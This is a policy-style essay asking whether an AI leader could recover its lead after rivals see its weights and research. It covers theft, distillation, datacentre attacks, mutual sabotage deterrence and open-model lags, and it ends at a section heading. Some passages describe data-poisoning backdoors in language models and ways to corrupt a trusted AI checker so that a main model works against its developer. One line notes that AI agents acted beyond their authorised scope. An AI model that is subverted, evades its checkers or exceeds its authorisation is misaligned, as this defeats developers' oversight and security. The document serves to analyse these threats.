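# Whether a lead in AI can survive rivals seeing the model weights and research results

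## The claim that a watched leader can stay ahead

A few American companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and Chinese companies follow some months behind. Much of the gap between them is information, which spies can copy. American officials and researchers have therefore come to treat the theft of AI models, and of the knowledge behind them, as a threat to national security. Many of them think a country has no meaningful lead if its rival can copy its AI. A smaller number think a leader with far more computing power could survive a period in which its rival sees everything, then close the leak and pull ahead again.

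The leader is the developer or state that is ahead in AI, and the rival is the one that can see the leader's work. Most people who discuss the question have the United States and China in mind. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published in late 2026 by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, put American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's and the best Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones. The same reasoning would apply to two companies or any other pair of states.

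### What a rival can copy and what it cannot

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, stored in a file. Training produces the model by adjusting the weights repeatedly until the model performs well. Training a leading model costs tens of millions of dollars or more, but copying the file costs almost nothing. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model or train it further for other purposes.

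Research results are the algorithms, training methods, code and experimental findings used to produce the weights, including findings from failed experiments. A thief who has them can build the next model, whereas the weights alone provide only one finished model.

Compute means the AI chips a party can use and the calculation they deliver. Developers need it to train models, test ideas and run finished models. Nobody can copy a chip over a network, so a rival that takes every file the leader owns still has to use its own hardware.

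Hardware matters more once AI systems do research themselves, because a company with twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher. Takeoff is the period in which AI systems do so much AI research that progress becomes far faster. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a century's worth of technological progress could fit into a decade once AI meaningfully substitutes for human researchers. They expect this even if AI does not speed up its own improvement and compute stops growing. Their estimate is for technology in general, and AI itself could progress faster or slower.

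The lead is the time between the leader reaching a given level of AI capability and the rival reaching it. The exposure period is the time during which the rival can see the leader's weights and research results.

### Why anyone wants a lead

AI safety researchers most often argue for a lead because it gives the leader time to work on safety. Developers do not yet know how to make sure that a highly capable AI system does what they intend, and a leader with a close rival has little time to stop and find out. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that a lead of one to two years would give a reasonable margin. He wrote that the leader could then spend an extra six months on safety research in the middle of takeoff, or direct its AI systems to defensive work after somebody invents a new weapon of mass destruction, but that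 a lead of one or two months would allow neither. A lead only helps safety if the leader uses the extra time for safety work, and a company with domestic competitors close behind may feel that it has none to spare.

A lead also brings bargaining power. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a later essay in the series, Aschenbrenner argues that only American leadership offers a realistic path to a nonproliferation regime that would keep the most dangerous AI from spreading. A state far ahead has much more to offer the others in return for restraint than a state level with them.

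The military reason is the most contested. Aschenbrenner expects whoever leads on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to hold a decisive military advantage. The forum essay *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* considers how long a lead one faction would need for a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), meaning the ability to take over the world, whether or not it tries. A thirty-year technological lead was probably enough during and after the industrial revolution, and the essay conjectures that the lead needed shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up. If progress were ten times as fast, three years would be enough, and if it were a hundred times as fast, under four months would be. A lead of a few months could therefore matter a great deal during takeoff.

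Introducing a podcast episode on nuclear weapons, Luisa Rodriguez reports her guests' view that AI might improve a first strike without ever making one safe to launch. No state can test a first strike on the actual target, and some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. A strike that works 95% of the time still leaves the attacker open to retaliation. If her guests are right, a short lead loses much of its military value, but the time it gives for safety work is still valuable.

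### The common view

The forum post *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* roughly states the usual opinion that if the loser of the race can easily steal the winner's weights, the winner will not have a lead for long. The post adds that because theft makes winning less valuable, better security makes winning more valuable and might encourage countries to race.

Aschenbrenner states the common view in full. He thought stealing weights mattered little in 2024, because a copy of GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models, would not help China much without the methods used to build it. But he argues that weights become decisive once a model can do AI research. A rival that steals such a model just before takeoff can put it to work immediately, even if the rival had been far behind. "Any lead the US had would vanish," he writes. He argues that without better security, American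 companies are building advanced AI for the Chinese Communist Party.

Research results worried him more at the time. He estimated that better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given level of performance by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of roughly three. If kept secret, several years of such gains could give American companies an advantage equivalent to having 10 to 100 times more compute. If a leader has ten times the rival's chips and algorithms that are ten times as efficient, its effective advantage is a hundredfold. Once the rival can read the algorithms, only the tenfold advantage in chips remains, so any argument that the leader can still win has to rest on chips.

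Some of Aschenbrenner's opponents already believed in 2024 that the United States would stay slightly ahead despite leaks. He replied that China might build datacentres faster and take fewer precautions, and that Russia, Iran and North Korea could steal the same files. Even if the United States did finish first, he argued, a margin of a month or two would leave no time to make the technology safe. This last point is the hardest to answer, because a lead of a few weeks has very little of the value of a longer one.

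Aschenbrenner's mid-2024 essay predicted that American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026, but outsiders cannot confidently judge the forecast because successful spies have good reason to keep quiet. China had not outbuilt the United States in chips, if the estimate from 80,000 Hours is roughly right, and its models had not caught up. They had stayed close, though, and copying may be part of the reason. In September 2026, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*, three American security agencies alleged that distillation was at the core of several Chinese companies' AI development. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the other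 model's abilities. The developer Anthropic separately alleged that three Chinese laboratories had drawn over 16 million exchanges from its Claude model through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. China's government rejected the agencies' accusations. Distillation requires no break-in, and it is not one of the two kinds of theft that Aschenbrenner wanted the laboratories to prevent.

### The counter-argument

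The opposing case comes from an online exchange in autumn 2025 among people who work on AI safety. One had written that security during takeoff was crucial. A reply granted the worst case, in which adversaries can see the leader's weights and everything else it does, and then described how the leader might recover.

The leader divides its compute between AI research and defensive security research. The rival reads all of this research and divides its own, smaller compute between AI research and attacks on the leader's security. Since the leader has much more compute, its defenses should improve faster than the rival's attacks. At some point fairly early in takeoff, the leader becomes protected against spying. The rival keeps what it has already copied but gets nothing new. Each side then relies on its own compute, so the leader goes through the rest of takeoff faster.

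How much the leader gains depends on when it cuts off the rival's access. Suppose the leader has ten times the rival's compute and, generously, that research speed rises in proportion to compute. If a year of the leader's work remains at that point, the rival needs ten years to do the same work. If only a week remains, the rival needs ten weeks, and the leader ends up about two months ahead. Aschenbrenner's complaint about thin margins would then fully apply.

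Exposure also hurts the leader because the rival has both sides' findings, while the leader has only its own. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute will not add much across AI research as a whole, but it could add a good deal in one narrow field if it put all its resources there. The obvious choice is breaking into the leader's systems.

The reply's author called the plan extremely risky and the leader's position terrible, but still saw a good chance that the plan would more or less work. Success would depend on the speed of takeoff and on the offence-defence balance, which is how much effort a successful attack takes compared with preventing it. The author added that the leader could gain an advantage even while exposed, for example with research that pays off only on a type of chip the rival lacks. The author claims that a leader whose secrecy has failed may still have a way to win,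 and does not suggest that security is unimportant.

This argument differs from Aschenbrenner's mainly on how fast security can improve. He thought that protecting weights against a determined state would require new hardware, different datacentres and repeated rounds of testing, which would probably take years. A leader that reached takeoff unprepared would have to choose between pressing on, which would arm its rival, and waiting until the security work was done. The counter-argument depends on the leader's own AI systems doing that work quickly enough that it never has to choose. Nobody has yet tried this against a hostile state.

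### Four premises

The counter-argument holds only if four claims are all true. Any of them could turn out to be false, and an analyst should know in advance what evidence would show that.

1. The leader controls its datacentres. It decides what runs on its chips, and no enemy can destroy them or secretly turn them to other work. A rival that can only read the leader's files learns what the defenders are doing, whereas one that can alter them can commit sabotage and stop the defensive work altogether. Hardware is one way in: *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project built from existing supply chain components could carry Chinese trojan horses deep into its datacentres. The premise fails if the rival can shut down, damage or reprogram a large share of the leader's compute, or if it has people on the staff who can do so.

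2. One project has much more compute than any rival. A national total can mislead here. If the United States has 16 times China's compute but four American companies hold equal shares and keep their work from one another, each has four times China's total. A Chinese project that pooled its country's chips and spied on all four companies would face a much smaller gap than the headline figure suggests. The premise fails if the rival comes close to the leading project's research compute by building, buying, smuggling or renting chips, or if the leading country cannot bring its own chips together in time.

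3. Defensive work succeeds before the rival's attacks and research do decisive damage. Estimates that assume human labour are discouraging. A security expert told Aschenbrenner that China could probably still take the weights after a full private crash programme, if the theft were its first priority. Lisa Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a conference talk, described a task force of around 40 people that hoped to give American laboratories the option of the highest security level on a standard five-level scale within three years. Protection also slows research. Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, notes that fewer people can contribute when fewer can reach the weights, and that dividing up information leaves fewer eyes on each problem. The premise fails if the slow parts of the work are ones AI cannot hurry, such as replacing hardware, or if the rival's AI finds new ways in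 as fast as the leader closes the old ones. It also fails if the rival can do irreparable harm with what it copies before the leak is shut.

4. Enough of takeoff remains afterwards for the compute ratio to count. This ratio is the leader's research compute divided by the rival's, and it produces a lead only over time. The premise fails if the leader is already close to the capability level that matters when it shuts the rival out, because the rival then holds nearly everything it needs. It also fails if extra compute turns out to add little to the speed of research, for instance because progress comes to depend on a few ideas that either side could have.

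The third and fourth premises are in tension. A leader that spends longer on its defences is more likely to get them right, but it also lets the rival copy more of the progress made during takeoff. Faster AI research alone does not resolve this tension, because it could shorten both the security work and the remaining takeoff.

Control of the datacentres comes first, because a leader without it cannot carry out the rest of the plan. Next come how much the rival gains from copying and how much more compute the leader has, followed by how long it takes to shut the rival out and the balance between attack and defence. The speed of takeoff comes last, because the leader cannot work out the value of the remaining time without knowing how long the exposure period lasts.

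## Check who controls the leader's datacentres

Computer security has three basic aims. Confidentiality means outsiders can't read a system's contents, integrity means they can't alter the system, and availability means it runs when its owner needs it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) gives an AI example of a threat to each: stealing a model's weights, planting a hidden behaviour in a leading model, and flooding a datacentre with so much traffic that it stops working.

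The argument that a leader can recover even when rivals see its weights and research results assumes that confidentiality is lost, but it still depends on integrity and availability. An advantage in compute is worth little if a rival can corrupt the leader's research or switch off its chips, so an analyst should check who controls the datacentres before estimating anything else.

### Datacentres destroyed or cut off from power

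Large datacentres are easy to find and hard to protect. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that the biggest ones take up too much space and give off too much heat to be easily put underground. An attacker could disable a datacentre by cutting off its power or cooling, without hitting the chips.

In March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) datacentres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said the sites supported enemy intelligence work, according to The News International's *AI data centres become new frontline in modern warfare*. TechTarget's *Middle East AWS attack highlights data center vulnerabilities* reported that nearly 60 AWS services went down and that AWS confirmed structural damage, power failures, fire, and water damage from fire suppression.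 Six months later, AWS still could not restore data stored only at two of the sites, though most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups.

Mint's *Decoded* reported that in October Ukrainian drones struck three datacentres belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex. The sites housed three supercomputers built with American Nvidia chips, which Russia has trouble replacing. Yandex said that several modules of its 63-megawatt Kaluga datacentre were completely out of operation. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* reported that nobody had confirmed the datacentre was the intended target.

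These strikes show how easily datacentres break, but they are weaker evidence of whether China would attack one in the United States. Both happened in open wars and at fairly short range, whereas a strike on American soil would be an attack on a nuclear power. But American companies also run datacentres in the Gulf, and an analyst should count the chips there separately. The leader would certainly notice a missile strike and would probably notice a cyberattack on its power supply, though it might at first mistake the cyberattack for an accident. It can be much less sure of preventing either. Guards and fences do not stop air strikes, so the datacentres' safety depends mostly on distance, air defence and the rival's fear of retaliation.

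### Tampering with data, code and chips

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish between sabotaging a model and subverting it. Sabotage makes the model worse at its work, and developers can detect it fairly easily by measuring performance. Subversion makes the model serve the attacker, often only when a particular word or situation triggers this behaviour, so the model can do well on every benchmark. The behaviour stays dormant during normal testing, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which sums up an American intelligence research programme on the problem. In one of the report's examples, an attacker could poison the training data of an AI system that watches a network for intruders, teaching it to ignore any traffic that carries a hidden mark.

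The leader's defensive research would rely on AI models to find weaknesses and write repairs. If those models are subverted, more compute only produces more bad repairs. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model that Chinese operatives poison in 2028. It adds subtle bugs only when it recognises American software, and its developer takes nine months to notice. In their story, the operatives first have to work out how the developer filters its training data, so that the poison gets through. A rival that could already read the leader's code could skip this step.

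An attacker may need to poison only a little training data. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour with a trigger) in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Leading models are far larger, so the result may not carry over. A simple backdoor is also much easier to plant than a lasting loyalty to a foreign government. Banerjee and Aarne thought existing models were not yet capable enough to act on such a loyalty.

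Tampered chips may be harder still to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses a datacentre that rival states could both trust. It says it is unclear what would convince both sides that none of the many companies in the chip supply chain had introduced a weakness, and that the work might take years. It also says several layers of ordinary security might be enough even if the chips were insecure. A leader needs to convince only itself, but it buys from the same suppliers. *America's Superintelligence Project* adds that nobody can rework a chip design overnight. A leader that discovered bad chips during takeoff could disconnect them, but it would then have fewer chips to use.

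The leader can look for unexplained drops in performance, or run the same job on different makes of chip and compare the results. It can be fairly confident of catching a model that has become worse this way, but good performance is little assurance that nobody has tampered with the model.

### Saboteurs on the staff

A researcher with legitimate access can corrupt data or code without breaking in. Sabotage can look like bad luck, because experiments fail and programs have bugs even when everybody is honest. Warning signs include repeated failures around one person's work, unreviewed changes, and access to systems unrelated to the person's job.

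The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sorts staff into five levels, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at each higher level, and requires two people to approve critical operations on the most protected models. SL5 is the top level of a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research institute, and should plausibly stop an operation by about 1,000 experts with a budget of up to a billion dollars. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help. Until that is settled, a leader should have only moderate confidence in its staff. The two-person rule probably helps more than another interview would, because a rival then has to recruit two people.

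Thiergart and colleagues also treat AI models that act against their developer as insider threats, although their draft has no measures specific to such models. In 2026, AI agents at leading laboratories acted outside the scope their developers had authorised. An investigator who finds unapproved work on the leader's machines therefore cannot assume a foreign state is responsible.

### A rival running its own work on the leader's machines

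A rival inside the leader's network might secretly use the chips without disrupting anything. It could run the leader's own models as AI researchers without moving the weights. Only the findings would have to leave the datacentre, and they might fit in a few pages of text, so limits on outgoing data would do little to stop this.

Stolen computing time also lowers the compute ratio from both sides, because the leader loses what the rival gains. If the leader has ten times the rival's compute and the rival secretly uses a tenth of the leader's, the leader is left with nine times the rival's original compute and the rival has twice its original amount, so the ratio falls from 10 to 4.5. Destroying half of the leader's chips would only have cut it to 5. In general, if the rival takes a share *s* of the leader's compute, a ratio of *k* becomes *k*(1 − *s*)/(1 + *ks*). With a tenth stolen, the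 ratio stays below nine however many chips the leader owns.

Stolen compute would show up as electricity use and chip hours that the approved jobs do not explain. The leader would probably notice the loss of a tenth of its compute, since its researchers compete for chips. It might well overlook the theft of one per cent hidden inside a large job, but that would only reduce a tenfold compute advantage over the rival to ninefold. The leader can therefore be fairly confident of detecting the thefts that matter most, provided the rival has not altered the usage records too.

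### Sabotage may be easier than theft

One AI safety researcher argued in 2025 that an attacker could cause a catastrophe with a developer's AI even if nobody could steal the weights. The weights of a leading model may fill terabytes, whereas most experimental results are small, so a developer can severely restrict outgoing data and still do research. It cannot restrict incoming data nearly as much, because training uses large amounts of outside material, and an attacker may still be able to get something harmful in that way.

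If the developer's AI would work against its developer given the chance, the developer has to rely on safeguards, such as a more trusted AI that checks the main one's output. An attacker then only has to corrupt the checker, for example by planting a backdoor through its training data, and the main AI will act against the developer. If the AI is well behaved, the developer will probably keep fewer safeguards, and the attacker only has to turn one copy of the AI against its developer. Simple prompts were often enough to make the models of the time ignore their training, so the researcher expected turning a copy to be much easier than stealing the weights.

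The draft SL5 standard supports the point about data. It physically limits how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights. For incoming data, it instead requires isolation, automated checks and human review. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available checks are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

It is less certain that corrupted data would lead to catastrophe. A developer can use several independent checkers, and an attacker normally cannot tell in advance whether its poisoned data will work, though a rival with a copy of the leader's weights can practise on the copy. The rival may also lack a motive, since an out-of-control AI could harm it too, and the researcher expected states to be less interested in sabotage than in theft. Even so, the rival could ruin the leader's recovery without causing a catastrophe, because it would only have to corrupt enough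 of the security work to keep the leak open.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A rival that can sabotage the leader still needs a reason to do so. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states would sabotage a competitor's project rather than let it gain sole control of superintelligence. They would start with covert interference and move on to open cyberattacks or missile strikes if necessary. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and proposes using the threat to deter such projects. Hendrycks and Khoja later wrote that a large fleet of AI systems doing fully automated AI research would clearly justify disruption. The watched leader would be running such a fleet when it tried to shut its rival out and pull ahead.

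Better security could provoke an attack. MAIM's supporters advise states not to protect their projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone and would be dangerously unstable. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), security in a world of mutual sabotage must be strong enough to keep models from non-state groups but weak enough for states to watch and sabotage one another. A leader that stopped rivals from seeing its weights and research results would deliberately end that balance.

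The main published criticism of MAIM is that states cannot observe each other well enough. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argued that chips and datacentres are poor guides to progress, because a new algorithm can matter as much and is harder to see. A breakthrough might also come faster than spies could report it. A state could then attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the race to superintelligence creates these dangers with or without MAIM, and that inspections could reduce them. They also expected automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. But they accepted that a nervous state might attack too early.

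MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, a single-author essay, questions whether sabotage would achieve enough. Developers watch training closely and can return to an earlier copy of a model if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. In tabletop exercises the author had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects without stopping them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer similar objections by saying that sabotage can be useful without stopping a determined state, because guarding against it diverts resources from research.

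Delay alone could defeat a leader with a small lead. If the leader shuts its rival out so late that the leader gains only about two months, and sabotage then delays the leader by three months, the rival finishes first. The same delay would hardly matter to a leader that was years ahead.

The observability problem is smaller when a rival can see the leader's plans. The rival can read when automated research begins, which training runs matter and when the security work is due to finish, so it is less likely to attack a harmless project by mistake or miss its chance. While the rival is still copying, sabotage would cut off its own supply of results. As the date of its exclusion approaches, it has less to lose and still has good access, so the leader is probably in most danger just before closing the leak.

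Experts disagree about how to discourage such an attack. In *AI Security Priorities*, by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), more than 20 leaders and specialists ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the top priority. But threats work poorly against covert sabotage if the leader cannot tell an attack from a fault. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the AI industry resilient enough to withstand attacks, and Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint. Resilience suits a leader whose rivals can see its work, because much of it does not depend on secrecy. For example, a rival may know that the leader keeps offline copies of its models at several sites and still be unable to reach them.

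## List what the rival gains from weights and from research results

If the leader keeps control of its datacentres and the rival can only read what is in them, the rival can still copy the weights of finished models and the research results behind them. An analyst should estimate these losses separately, because stolen weights are useful at once but lose value as newer models appear, while research results make every later model cheaper to train.

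### Stolen weights

A rival that copies the weights gets a working model without paying to train one. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 11 times as much computation to train as Kimi K2.5, a leading Chinese model of early 2026, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Hardware that could train Kimi K2.5 in two months would therefore need almost two years to train GPT-5, while copying the weights might take days or weeks.

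A rival with the weights can run the model, train it further and strip out its safeguards. It can also use the model to write training examples for its own models. Its supply of chips limits how many copies it can run. If the leader can run 100,000 copies as AI researchers and the rival has a tenth of the chips, the rival can run about 10,000, which would still be an enormous research staff by today's standards.

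Weights also go out of date. GPT-4 was well worth stealing in March 2023. In December 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-V3, which scores higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a combined score from many benchmarks. Anybody could then download a better model for free. A model that can do AI research should hold its value longer, which is why Aschenbrenner worried most about a theft just before takeoff.

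### Research results

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, examines how developers could protect the techniques and know-how that make AI systems cheaper or better. It illustrates what a thief gains with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A spy who learned the method before its inventors published it would have had no new model to run, but could have improved every language model trained afterwards.

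DeepSeek's spending gives a rough idea of how much a finished recipe saves. The company reported spending $5.6 million on compute for DeepSeek-V3's final training run, excluding earlier research and experiments. Analysts estimate that it has spent well over $500 million on hardware in total, though the two figures are not directly comparable because the hardware also served other purposes. A thief with the recipe could go almost straight to the final run and skip most of the failed experiments.

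Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. This is close to Aschenbrenner's estimate of a threefold saving each year. At that rate, *t* years of research results divide the compute needed by about 3^*t*, which is 1.7 for six months and nine for two years. If AI made algorithmic progress ten times as fast, two years of results would arrive in about ten weeks, and a rival would gain a great deal from even a short leak.

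The eight-month figure comes from data that end in 2023, but newer models allow a crude check. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months after GPT-4, beat it with less than a sixth of the training compute, which implies a saving of at least 2.8-fold a year. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 implies a far higher rate, since it matched Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months before, with about an eighth of the compute. These savings may partly reflect causes other than better algorithms, such as better data, distillation or wasteful training by the earlier developer, and the compute figures are estimates. Threefold a year still looks like a reasonable starting assumption, but an analyst should also try a higher rate.

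Research results, however, account for only part of progress. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the training compute of leading models grows roughly fivefold a year. Multiplied by threefold gains from algorithms, that gives about fifteenfold growth a year, with algorithms contributing around two-fifths on a logarithmic scale. A rival that reads everything gets the algorithmic gains without doing the research, but it still needs chips for the rest.

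### Why results are harder to protect than weights

A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but research results are spread across laptops, shared documents, chat messages and the memories of everyone who worked on them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. For example, the attention mechanism is central to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, yet it is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Some insights also leak through the product. Once competitors had seen a model that reasons at length before answering, they knew the approach worked, even if they did not know how to train one.

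The RAND team consulted 20 experts and identified 44 ways to steal insights. The experts considered human spying and careless staff highly feasible routes even for weak attackers. Software controls do little to stop an employee from explaining an idea to a friend.

The study mainly recommends dividing information into compartments so that no one person knows everything. It sets out five levels of protection. The first two are mostly good practice that a company can adopt quickly, such as encrypting devices and sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it. The third adds formal compartments and a programme to detect disloyal staff. At the top two levels, developers would need isolated buildings, government-style vetting, limits on travel and perhaps living quarters on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that might need this protection to begin planning early,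 because buildings and vetted staff can take years to arrange. They leave companies to decide which insights deserve protection.

In the study's illustration of the highest level, a researcher who needs information about another team's training recipe receives only a cleaned-up summary, carried by hand on removable media. She doesn't know who works on the other team. A spy recruited from her team could therefore betray only her team's work. But researchers often make progress by combining ideas from several fields, so separating teams this strictly would slow the leader down.

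The exposure period may therefore end at different times for weights and for research results. The leader might secure the weights of its newest model while people keep taking its ideas to the rival. The rival could then no longer copy finished models, but it could still train its own with the leader's latest methods. An analyst who uses one end date for both will probably overestimate the leader's recovery.

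### What the rival still has to supply

Besides chips, the rival needs training data. Weights and research results do not include it, although a thief with wide access might also take some. The rival can use a stolen model to generate replacement data, but this uses chips that it could otherwise use for research.

The rival also needs people who can make a training method work on its own machines. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a thief without enough compute, data and engineering talent would have little direct use for the method, but could sell it to somebody who has them. China has many capable AI engineers, so a shortage of skill would probably delay it only slightly. A stolen model that writes good code would reduce the shortage further.

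The most important thing the rival doesn't gain is the leader's future work. *2028* (2026), Anthropic's policy paper on competition with China, argues that finding better algorithms takes a great deal of compute because researchers have to run experiments. A developer with more chips can run more experiments and should find more improvements. Anthropic benefits from the export controls this argument supports, but the reasoning is plausible. The counter-argument depends on it, because the rival has to make its own discoveries once it is shut out.

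### What sets the copying delay

The copying delay is the time between the leader obtaining a model or result and the rival putting it to use. Nobody has published a good measurement of it, so an analyst has to estimate it from the steps involved.

To use the weights, the rival has to get the file out and then make the model run. Sending two terabytes takes about 19 days at ten megabits a second and under two days at a hundred. Limits on outgoing data can make the transfer take much longer. If the leader designed the model for chips the rival lacks, the rival's engineers also have to adapt the software that runs it, which might add weeks.

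A spy may read a research result in an hour, but the time until it is useful depends on the kind of result:

- A better way of prompting a finished model, or of connecting it to software tools, can work the same day.
- A method for improving a model after its main training may take days or weeks to apply to a model the rival already has.
- A better design for the main training run pays off only when the rival has trained its next large model. That could take months, and longer for a rival with few chips.

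The rival also has to work out which of the leader's thousands of experiments matter. Some insights lose their value quickly. A thief who needs two months to apply an improvement gains nothing if other developers will find it on their own within six weeks.

When the leader shuts the rival out, the rival's best stolen model will be behind the leader's by however long copying takes. A one-month delay matters little at today's pace. If research were going ten times as fast, that month would contain ten months of progress at today's pace, and the rival would start the rest of takeoff well behind. However, the delay may shrink, since AI systems could also help the rival transfer, adapt and test what it steals.

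### Learning from a model without stealing it

Rivals can gain a good deal from a model without obtaining its weights. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic alleges that three Chinese laboratories distilled Claude, with over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. The exchanges concentrated on what Claude did best: writing code, using software tools and reasoning through long tasks.

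According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which gives a student model worked examples to learn from. DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers during training. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's own reasoning. The companies reached Claude through resellers that ran large networks of false accounts, one with more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

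This account comes from the accuser, Anthropic, which says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses and details of the requests. It has not published the records, so outsiders cannot check them. Its post includes no reply from the three companies and uses the campaigns to argue for export controls. Some second-hand support comes from the Chinese side. Anthropic's *2028* cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that Chinese laboratories use distillation as a shortcut to avoid investing in their own data. OpenAI and Google have also publicly condemned the practice.

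How much distillation helped is unclear, because no published experiment compares these laboratories' models with versions trained without Claude's answers. Anthropic claims that their rapid progress depends significantly on capabilities taken from American models. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, takes a more moderate view and credits Chinese developers with excellent researchers, substantial compute and strong models of their own. On this view, distillation mainly lowers the cost of the last and most expensive part of catching up.

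Stealing Claude's weights would have helped the companies more than distillation did. They could have run the model itself, without accounts that Anthropic could close, and produced as many training examples as their chips allowed. The gain from distillation is therefore a minimum estimate of the gain from stealing the same model. Distillation works only on models that outsiders can use, so a leader that kept its best models for internal research during takeoff would prevent it, but the weights could still be stolen. The distillation campaigns therefore provide little evidence about how well a developer can guard an unreleased model.

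### How far behind open models are

Open models, whose weights anybody can download, show what developers can achieve without access to the leader's files. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. To measure the lag on a given day, its researchers took the best open model available and found the latest date when the leading model was not significantly better. When they required the open model to score higher than the leading model, the average lag rose to six months. The best open models scored about eight points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a gap similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

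Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the cyberattack abilities of GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a leading model from February 2026 on narrow tasks, and about as well as one from November 2025 on longer attacks against simulated networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of its findings, includes a similar comparison for GLM-5.3.

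| Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, general ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and American models, general ability, since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, cyberattacks, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Open and closed models, cyberattacks, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

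The real gap is probably larger than four months. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. *How far behind are open models*, a forum analysis, suggests that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show. The newsletter Interconnects adds that the usual comparisons test models in simple set-ups, without the coding tools that developers train them to use. Leading companies also have models they have not released, so counting the lag from release dates understates it.

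These lags measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes this from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present ability. The two are equal only if the follower keeps pace. If the leader's progress speeds up and the follower's does not, a follower that is four months behind today could need a year to catch up. Analysts of takeoff need the second figure, which nobody can observe in advance.

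The lag limits how much time a thief could save. If Chinese developers are within about half a year of the best released American models, stealing those models would save them at most about half a year. Stealing a more advanced internal model would save them more. During takeoff, half a year could cover most of the progress that matters, so theft could gain them a lot then even though it gains them little today.

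The lag is also a problem for the counter-argument. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Yet Z.ai makes some of the best open models and is only months behind. If a tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of a few months, the leader should not expect to pull years ahead just by having more chips. However, Chinese companies could read published research and query American models throughout this period, so the lag shows how much a compute advantage helps while information still flows. The leader in the counter-argument intends to stop that flow, so it would have to end distillation and keep its own publications from helping the rival, as well as catch spies.

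### Harms that need little compute

Some uses of a stolen model need so few chips that the compute ratio hardly matters. An analyst should list these uses separately, because a leader could be far ahead in research and still suffer their full effect.

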